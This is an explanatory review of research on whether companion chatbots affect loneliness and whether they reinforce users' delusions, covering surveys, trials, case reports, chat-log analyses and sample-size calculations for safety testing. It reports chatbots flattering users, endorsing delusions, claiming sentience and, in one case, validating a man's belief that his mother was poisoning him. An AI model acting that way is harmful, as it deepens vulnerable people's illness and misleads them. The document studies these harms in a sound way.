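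Repeated surveys don't remove every alternative explanation. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events and found that a break-up tended to reduce social connection but did not lead to more chatbot use. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though an event the surveys didn't cover might. For example, a woman who starts working nights may immediately chat more because nobody else is awake, then lose touch with her friends some months later. Her loneliness would wrongly appear in the equations as an effect of the chatbot.

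Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used old Reddit posts to cover a longer period. They compared 1,984 Replika users with three groups of similar Reddit users who had not posted about Replika, from a year before to a year after each Replika user's first post in a Replika forum. Expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose more among the Replika users than in any of the comparison groups. The Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers count as a good sign.

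Matching people on their past posts cannot account for something that happens just before they download the app. A bereavement, for example, could both lead someone to Replika and make them lonelier, and Replika users did write more about grief than two of the comparison groups. A first post in a forum may also come months after first use, so the "before" year may include time with the chatbot.

### When chatbots help

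Some experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) ran a week-long experiment. Participants felt less lonely after each day's session than before it, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. The control group's loneliness also fell over the week. The analysis excluded anyone who did not complete all seven days, which may have made the chatbot seem more effective than it was.

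It may be better to compare using a chatbot with other things a lonely person could do. Dunn, of the University of British Columbia (UBC), worked on a trial that randomly assigned students to chat with a supportive chatbot, chat with another student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among students who chatted with each other, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* cautions that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. The chatbot seemed to ease negative mood, and Dunn suggests that it might be more valuable to people with fewer chances to meet others.

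*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, fits that suggestion. People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with little human contact. But among the companionship users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Because people were surveyed only once, either result could reflect the effect of loneliness on AI use rather than the reverse.

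Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In another of Dunn's experiments, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and they were more likely to have the conversation than people who had talked to an AI about something unrelated.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can also run an experiment in which regular users stop using the product. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Those who complied received $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for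 one day.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the group that stopped using it for two weeks became less lonely than the other group. The table gives the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break | Statistically significant |
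|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | no |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | no |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | yes |

The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. In daily reports, the two-week group said they met more people, and the difference grew over the fortnight. Asked afterwards about their social lives, 41.5% of this group described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. About 8% said they had asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

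Two weeks without AI did not noticeably upset these users on average, which is some evidence against emotional dependence. But the researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would probably have refused. Surveys can also miss short bouts of distress, and diaries might catch more of them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean workers gave up chatbots for four days and wrote at least five diary entries a day.

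The effect on loneliness was small. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.19 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of at least 0.30. Their main analysis also differed from the one they had registered in advance, although the registered analysis gave a similar estimate.

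### What taking a chatbot away can reveal

Suppose a man has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years instead of phoning his sister. In a three-week trial with new users, someone like him might keep phoning her because the habit had not yet faded, and the trial would show no displacement. If researchers blocked ChatGPT after two years, he might start phoning her again within days, and they would see that it had displaced the calls. The four-week trials that gave people a chatbot could easily have missed such an effect.

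The break reduced loneliness more among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, which fits a harm that builds up slowly. How much time they spent on it each day made no difference. However, the researchers did not randomise how long people had used ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Experiments that remove AI will probably become more important as it gets harder to find people who have never used it.

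The experiment estimates the effect of giving up AI for two weeks, which may differ from the effect of never having used it during the previous two years. A two-week break is a novelty, and some participants said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.

### What participants knew and who left

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who believes that technology isolates people, and who is being paid to give it up, may expect to feel less lonely and answer accordingly. She may also phone her friends more, which would be a real change but one caused by taking part in the experiment. People will always know if they have had to give up a chatbot, but a trial that compares two versions of one can avoid this problem by not telling participants which version they have.

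The control group's one-day break was partly meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess. At best it hid the purpose only partly, since those participants had their assistants back the next day. But if people had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, their reported mood and wellbeing would probably have improved too. The gradual increase in daily contact is also more like a change in habits than the effect of an expectation people held from the first day.

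Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the group with $80 at stake, although the researchers had also hoped that a short break would keep the control group from dropping out faster. If the missing quarter of the control group had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed, that alone could account for a difference of 0.10. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the results for uneven dropout, which makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

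Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered another survey, and the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely. Its members reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The group that had stopped for longer may have cut down on other assistants, or the people who shared their records may have been unusual. If knowing their assignment led people to understate their AI use, that knowledge could also have affected their answers about loneliness.

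An independent record of social contact, such as the number of calls someone makes, would help to settle this, as would repeating the experiment with people who use chatbots for company. Two weeks without the chatbot could be much harder for someone like the woman in the new city than it was for people who used it mainly for work, so the researchers would need a plan for participants who became distressed.

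## Establishing whether chatbots reinforce delusions

Zhao and colleagues could ask people to give up AI assistants for two weeks because the request was unlikely to hurt anyone. The equivalent experiment on delusions would mean trying to make people ill, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who fell ill outside any study. Their chat logs leave little doubt that chatbots have agreed with users' delusions. It is much harder to tell whether the same people would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

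Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality and may also hear voices or think incoherently. People with psychosis have had delusions involving the technology of their day for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026). Therefore, a delusion about ChatGPT is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

### Four ways a chatbot could be involved

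Suppose a doctor first meets the man with the receipts in week six, when he is sleeping three hours a night. The chatbot may have triggered his illness, and he would have forgotten the receipts if it had called them a coincidence. It may have worsened an existing illness. It may have shaped only the content of his delusion, and without it he would have been just as ill but convinced that his television was sending the signals. Or he may have been falling ill anyway and turned to the chatbot because it would discuss the receipts at three in the morning. More than one of these explanations can apply, since an illness may lead someone to use a chatbot that then makes the illness worse.

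| Possibility | Pattern in the data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot triggers illness | People with no earlier symptoms fall ill more often after heavy use than similar people who use chatbots little |
| It worsens illness | Among people with the same early symptoms, those whose chatbot confirms their beliefs deteriorate faster, and they improve when they stop |
| It shapes the content | More delusions involve AI, but psychotic episodes become no more common or severe |
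| It attracts people already falling ill | Symptoms appear before use increases, and the illness then takes the same course whatever the chatbot replies |

There is some evidence that people prone to psychosis are drawn to chatbots. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026) reports a survey in which people at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but had more than twice the odds of using it several times a day. The researchers surveyed people only once, so heavy use could also have contributed to the symptoms that put people in the high-risk group. But if the symptoms usually come first, heavy users would be over-represented among new psychosis patients even if chatbots did no harm.

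*Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a paper by psychiatrists, suggests that chatbots worsen delusions by mirroring a user's language, tailoring replies to the person and agreeing too readily. It acknowledges that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### Press reports and clinical cases

Press reports and lawsuits are the weakest evidence about whether chatbots cause delusions. Journalists and lawyers look for striking cases, seldom have complete medical records, and rarely hear from people who had similar conversations and stayed well. They can establish what the chatbot wrote and when if someone has kept the chat log. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. That is enough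 to justify an investigation, but nobody knows how many cases the group never heard about, or how many of those people would have become delusional anyway.

One of the best-known press cases developed over some months. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who had a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt. He used ChatGPT in ordinary ways at first, but within a few months his conversations had become delusional, and according to the newspaper, the chatbot told him he was right to feel watched. In August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself. Morrin writes that the chatbot had at several points appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who read the transcripts, recognised a typical course of psychosis. This supports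 the view that the man was ill, but one would expect the same course if the illness had been developing by itself.

A clinical case report is stronger evidence because a doctor has examined the patient and can look for other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, the earliest from three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then had seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour before her parents took her to the emergency department. There, she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians.

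In this case the chatbot's claims came before the acute illness and resembled the delusions, which is consistent with the chatbot having contributed. But the girl also had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat, and confusion with fever can have a physical cause, so her doctors investigated her physical health extensively. They could not have determined from the sequence of events alone whether the chatbot, an infection or lack of sleep had mattered most.

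*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis began before his heavy chatbot use. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when a clinic diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot, instead of a few hours on gaming and social media. The heavy chatbot use cannot have triggered his illness, but it may have slowed his recovery. It is also possible that he withdrew to the chatbot because the medication was not working.

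Deterioration can be much faster. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose behaviour escalated over a single week. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to substance use, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. When a chatbot reinforces a delusion this quickly, the harm isn't slow, and a short trial could catch such cases if it included enough people at risk.

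### What the chat logs contain

Complete logs let researchers count what a chatbot did instead of relying on the replies a journalist or doctor chose to quote. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations between 19 users and chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They recruited some participants through a survey advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth, and others through the Human Line Project or journalists.

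The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the whole collection. It labeled 59,822 of the chatbots' messages, or 28.6%, as endorsing a delusion. Two users supplied almost half of all the messages, but the average across users was similar, at 29.4%, so those two do not explain the result. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages. In about a fifth of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient.

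The 28.6% is a share of everything the chatbots wrote, including replies about ordinary subjects, so it does not measure how often they agreed when a user stated a delusion. It also does not describe chatbot conversations in general, because all 19 people reported harm and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without logs from similar users who stayed well, we cannot tell whether the chatbots treated these 19 people differently.

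The labels are also imprecise. When the researchers checked 20 messages for each label, most human raters agreed with the model on nine of the 12 chatbot messages it had marked as endorsing a delusion, and on eight of 12 such user messages. Errors of this size would not change the general finding that chatbots often endorsed delusions, but they might make a comparison unreliable between two models whose rates differed by a few percentage points.

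In the logs of the 11 users whose messages had dates, the first and last messages were 346 to 1,006 days apart. These periods include ordinary use before anything went wrong, so they do not measure how long deterioration took. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about how their experiences developed. Many of the 19 users took part in these interviews, and their accounts matched their logs. The interviews therefore make the individual histories more credible but add few new cases.

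Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have become romantic and talked for longer. Their logs contain nothing that could separate these explanations, such as a random change in how the chatbot responded.

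### Did the chatbot lead or follow?

The order of messages gives some indication. If a chatbot only echoed its user, its delusional messages should not help to predict what the user writes next, once we know what the user wrote before. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with the logs of the same 19 people. In simplified form, their model for a user's next message is:

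log-odds of endorsing a delusion = a + b₁C + b₂U

Here a is the user's baseline, C is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and U is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to C or U, and its influence then fades with every turn. A matching equation describes the chatbot's next message.

The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed from it the chatbot's influence on the user. The test statistic for the difference was 2,988, and chance alone would produce a value above about 8 only one time in 20. With 390,000 messages, even a weak connection would pass this test, so the estimates of the influence's size and duration are more informative. The half-life in the table is the number of turns it takes for one message's influence to fall by half.

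| Earlier delusional messages by | Predict later ones by | Half-life in turns | Average multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatbot | chatbot | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| user | user | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| chatbot | user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| user | chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded so fast that its average effect was the smallest of the four. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest on average, as one would expect if models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a model endorses a delusion and whether it can recover after doing so. OpenAI's tests that start from long conversations containing bad replies already come close to this.

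The results count against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users, but they do not establish that the chatbots made anyone ill. Something missing from the model, such as a sleepless night or the start of a role-play, could lead both user and chatbot to write delusional messages, with the chatbot's happening to come first. The half-lives also last only a few turns, perhaps minutes of conversation, whereas an illness develops over days or months. The labels are based on what people wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believed it.

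In theory, a chatbot's agreement could be enough to mislead a careful person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a formal model of a user who updates beliefs rationally. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, a man starts out 1% sure that his receipts contain signals and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a real pattern as a false one. Each confirmation then doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven, so he is 56% sure. After ten he is 91% sure. If the chatbot would have confirmed any pattern he showed it, its answers contained no information, and he should still be only 1% sure. Clinical data are needed to establish whether real people become delusional in this way.

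### Counting cases in health records

Unlike most donated chat logs, health records include diagnoses and let researchers calculate how common a problem is among patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI, then read the notes. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis.

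Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The proportion was lower in both comparison groups, at eight of 28 (29%) among patients who had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and three of 17 (18%) among patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness.

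The same pattern could arise if people turn to chatbots when their first strange experiences begin, or if staff ask new patients more questions about their recent activities. A better study would compare first-episode patients who had used chatbots heavily with those who had not, following both groups from the same stage of illness.

A first episode of psychosis also does not mean that someone was previously well. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new ones in only three previously healthy people. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and one patient fitted no category. Worsening therefore seems more common than triggering, but the researchers had selected these patients because their notes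 described harm from a chatbot, and no category covered people whom a chatbot had merely attracted.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with the roughly 16 expected if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. GPT-4o's sycophancy might explain the excess, but by then more people were also using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases.

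Danish researchers had earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients, or 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38, or 0.02% of all patients. Other problems included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

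The Danish and American rates for delusions are similar, but neither measures how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so both studies could find only what someone happened to write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks that far more cases went unrecorded, and that mentions rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. But a mention in the notes does not show that the chatbot made the patient worse. Bergson and colleagues consider their figure consistent with OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania among weekly users, but the two are hard to compare because theirs is a share of patients over three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in one week.

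Including everyone in mental health care in the denominator also makes the problem look rarer among those most at risk. If one in 20 Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group, compared with 0.013% of all patients.

### Following people from before they fall ill

A linked prospective study would be the strongest of the observational designs. Researchers would enrol people before the outcome occurs, collect their chat logs with consent, and link the logs to later health records. They could then see whether symptoms or heavy use came first, and whether people with similar early symptoms fared worse when the chatbot agreed with them. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs, but none of the evidence above comes from such a study.

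Morrin proposes that clinicians build a surveillance system for cases in which chatbots may have reinforced delusions. Clinicians would submit brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate transcripts. Researchers would link these to records of hospital admissions, compulsory treatment, changes in medication and self-harm. Because the transcripts and records are sensitive, Morrin wants researchers to collect as little as possible, store names separately and work in secure systems.

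If doctors reported only the cases they already suspected, however, the system would have the same main weakness as the record searches. A clinic would learn more by asking every new patient with psychosis which chatbots they used, how often, when they started, and when their first symptom appeared. Most would probably report nothing that links a chatbot to their illness, and researchers need to count them too. Researchers also need to compare the patients with similar people who did not fall ill, because they cannot tell from patients alone whether chatbots make psychosis more likely.

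Even then, the man might argue harder because he is becoming more ill, and his chatbot might agree with him more because he argues harder. Only random assignment could rule that out.

### Experiments that stop short of delusion

Suppose researchers randomly gave half of a group of healthy volunteers a chatbot that confirmed any strange idea, then waited to see who became psychotic. If the chatbot did cause delusions, some volunteers could lose their jobs, relationships or lives, for no benefit to themselves. Consent would offer little protection, because someone who becomes delusional may no longer be able to judge whether to withdraw. If the researchers stopped at the first warning sign, the trial would end before anyone developed the delusions it was meant to study.

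Measuring early changes and then stopping is still useful, provided the changes are small and reversible. Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation. A trial can also give some participants a version that researchers expect to be safer than the chatbot those participants already use, so that nobody is assigned to something worse.

The outcomes Morrin recommends correspond to features of delusions. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to conflicting evidence, so experimenters can ask participants how certain they are of a harmless idea, show them evidence against it, and ask again. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population and that clinically serious ones involve more conviction, preoccupation and distress. Certainty measures conviction, and a strong urge to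 continue the conversation may be an early sign of preoccupation.

For example, participants could rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that a pattern in some random numbers means something. In a hypothetical result, certainty rises from 30 to 50 with a sycophantic chatbot and from 30 to 35 with a neutral one. Everyone then watches a demonstration that random numbers often contain such patterns. Certainty falls by 5 points in the sycophantic group and by 20 in the neutral group. The sycophantic chatbot would have made people more certain and less open to correction, within an hour and without making anyone ill. The researchers would explain the experiment afterwards and check that certainty had returned to normal.

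Sleep takes longer to study but is easier to verify, since participants can wear a device that records it. The researchers would need to measure it for some nights before the first conversation, because sleeplessness can be an early symptom of mania or psychosis and can also make them worse. Participants could also report how agitated they felt after each conversation, which might explain any poor sleep.

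All these outcomes are proxies, and researchers don't yet know whether a 20-point rise in certainty about random numbers predicts anything about psychosis. Clinicians could help find out by asking consenting patients the same questions after their ordinary chatbot conversations. If the patients whose certainty rose most were later more likely to relapse, developers would have better reason to use the measure when comparing models.

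## Working out how many users and how many weeks are needed

The number of people a study needs depends largely on how common the harm is, and the number of weeks on how soon it begins. A trial that measures people's certainty gets useful data from every participant, while one that waits for someone to become delusional may follow thousands of people who all stay well. Short calculations can show whether a developer's study had a fair chance of finding the harm it was designed to detect. The examples below use simplified, illustrative numbers unless a source is named.

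### When nobody in a test is harmed

A developer tests a model on n people and none of them shows a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule back to 1975 in the medical literature.

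With 1,000 testers and no cases, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.3%. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A week's test with no cases would therefore not rule out a model whose users showed such signs four times as often. If the true rate were 0.07%, about half of all tests with 1,000 people would find no cases. Bringing the limit down to 0.07% would take about 4,300 testers with no cases.

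The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are much higher because there are fewer people. If 50 of the 1,000 testers had a history of psychosis and none relapsed, the upper limit on the relapse rate for people like them would be 6%.

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many people they studied, and for how long. If the developer's method would have caught only half of the cases, the limit for 1,000 testers doubles to 0.6%. If the developer had no way of noticing the harm, the test gives no limit.

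### Comparing two versions

Some people will show signs of psychosis whichever chatbot they use, so a developer usually needs to know whether a new version has more cases than the old one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates with the old and new versions, and n the number of users in each group. The difference between the rates that the developer observes will vary by chance, and its standard error measures how much:

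standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. The 80% is the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

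n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a slightly longer formula that produces almost the same answer for rare harms.

Suppose the new version raises the rate by a quarter, from 0.07% to 0.0875%. The top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.001574, or 0.01234, and the bottom is 0.000175², or about 0.0000000306, so the developer needs roughly 403,000 users in each group. It would then expect 282 cases in the group using the old version and 353 in the group using the new one. It has to distinguish this difference of 71 cases from chance variation of about 25, the square root of the total number of cases.

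For an outcome measured on a scale, such as a dependence questionnaire, the top of the fraction becomes 2.8² × 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The bottom is the squared difference between the two averages.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania, a quarter more | 0.07% | 0.0875% | 403,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania, twice as many | 0.07% | 0.14% | 33,600 |
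| A common yes-or-no sign, a quarter more | 10% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| Average dependence score | average | 0.2 standard deviations higher | 392 |

Small trials can study dependence but not psychosis, because everyone who fills in the questionnaire provides a score, whereas only about one user in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had 2,028 people, enough to detect quite small average differences in attachment. But in any one week, only one or two people across all its conditions would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania.

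The developer also has to decide how small a difference is worth detecting. Hickey and colleagues point out that this takes knowledge of the subject, so a statistician cannot settle it alone. Among 500 million weekly users, even a rise of a quarter in a rate of 0.07% would mean about 87,500 more people with such signs each week. But a trial with 403,000 users in each group could detect a change of 0.006 standard deviations in a dependence score, which nobody would notice in their own life. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of users needed, so the developer should choose the difference before the trial and explain the choice.

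A trial that recruited only people with ten times the usual rate of harm would need about 40,000 users in each group, instead of 403,000, to detect a 25% rise in that rate. A trial could also count several related harms as one outcome. This would produce more cases, but a fall in one harm could then offset a rise in another.

### Why a million users for a week is not enough

Medical researchers often measure exposure in person-years. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year, as do 52 people followed for a week each. A million users followed for one week contribute about 19,000 person-years, but they provide no information about the sixth week of use because none of them has reached it.

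More people can make up for fewer weeks only if the risk is the same in every week. In the next example, a harm never occurs in a user's first four weeks and then affects one user in 10,000 each week. A developer could watch users for the same total time in three ways:

| Length of stage | Users | Total user-weeks | User-weeks after week four | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 |
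| 4 weeks | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 80 |

The result of the one-week stage applies only to the first week of use, though it looks the most reassuring. With no cases among 1.2 million users, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.00025% for the share of users harmed in that week. About 0.08% of users would come to harm within 12 weeks, over 300 times that limit.

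A long test also needs many users. To detect a new version that doubled this 12-week risk from 0.08% to 0.16%, the developer would need to follow about 29,000 users in each group for the full 12 weeks.

The developer has to count those weeks from when each user started. If the 100,000 users joined at a steady pace during the 12-week stage, they would have used the model for six weeks on average by the end, and the developer would expect 27 cases instead of 80. A table showing how many people reached each week of use is therefore more useful than a report that the stage "lasted 12 weeks".

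It is harder to say when exposure began for someone who has used an older version for two years. He may already be used to confiding in the chatbot, so a harm that takes nine weeks to develop in a newcomer might appear in his first week with the new model. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but a result from experienced users may not hold for new ones.

### Whether early results predict later ones

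Companies that run A/B tests have long wanted faster results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments in the industry typically run for three days to three months, and in a study of 13 organisations, most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

Most of the experts thought a change that looks good early on rarely turns out to be bad later. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, for example, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The exceptions tend to involve changes in the quality of what people see. Facebook once removed some of the signals that kept clickbait and other poor material out of a random group of users' feeds. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less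 active.

The Netflix figure is encouraging for a developer who wants to predict how much people will use a chatbot, but it is much less relevant to slow harms. Such tests usually measure the same thing early and late, and a harm that begins in week five can't be measured in week two. The experts also said that early measurements work poorly for infrequent, one-off events such as travel bookings, and a first psychotic episode is infrequent too.

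Dependence is a better candidate, since researchers can measure it every week and see whether it is rising. But they still need some long experiments to learn which early measurements predict later dependence. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for finding useful early measures or checking them. They were writing mainly about search engines and recommendation systems, but suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem.

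### Dropout

Studies need more people than the formulas give because some participants leave. Hickey and colleagues correct for this by dividing the required number by the share of people expected to stay. If 40% are expected to leave, a requirement of 403,000 users in each group becomes about 670,000.

Because users leave over time, the later weeks also have the fewest users. If 5% of the remaining users left each week in the 12-week example, the expected number of cases would drop from 80 to 55, even though more than half of the users would still be there in the last week.

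Recruiting more users does not help if the people who leave are the ones who came to harm. Someone admitted to hospital with psychosis will probably stop logging in, just like someone who got bored, so the developer would have to contact a sample of those who left and ask why.

### Imperfect detection

No developer can have a psychiatrist examine 800,000 people, so a study of this size has to rely on software that flags worrying conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms from its own system to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

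Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 700 of them have signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 80% of these, or 560 people, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, or 999 people. Nearly two thirds of the people it flags don't have these signs.

If a new version raised the true rate by a quarter, the number of people flagged would rise by only 9%, because the number of false alarms would stay about the same. The developer would need about 1.3 million users in each group to detect the change, more than three times as many as with perfect detection. Having clinicians review the flagged conversations would remove many false alarms and reduce the number of users needed.

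These figures are valid only if the detector works equally well on both versions. If the new model asks fewer questions about strange beliefs, users may write less about them, and the detector would then find fewer cases even if just as many people are ill. A larger study would not correct this error, and it would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

### Repeated looks at the data

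Each time a developer checks the results during a 12-week stage, a significant difference has another opportunity to appear by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this happens when two treatments are equally good and each check tests for a difference at the 5% level.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Stricter level at each look that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
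|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The stricter levels work only if the researchers decide in advance how many times they will look. Another method, O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, requires very strong evidence at the early looks and less towards the end. In simulations of A/B tests with one early look, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that these boundaries added less than 4% to the largest number of users a test might need.

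Tracking many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the results many times does. A developer who tests 20 unrelated outcomes once each has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Pocock suggests giving one outcome priority and using the others to check whether the results form a consistent pattern.

A developer might reasonably pause a release on weaker evidence than it would need to conclude that the new model is harmful, because a false alarm may be acceptable if it leads only to a short pause. Stopping the study early because the two groups look alike is riskier. In the A/B test simulations, doing this without a proper correction left the tests with much less power than intended. Such a rule could also end the study in week three when the harm doesn't begin until week five.

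### What drug regulators ask for

Medicines that people take for years raise the same questions. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for testing drugs. Its guideline E1, *Population Exposure* (1995), sets out how many people should normally have taken a drug before approval, if the drug is for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. The last column shows what a company could conclude from the rule of three if a particular harm never occurred.

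| Time on the drug | People | 95% upper limit with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, including short | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

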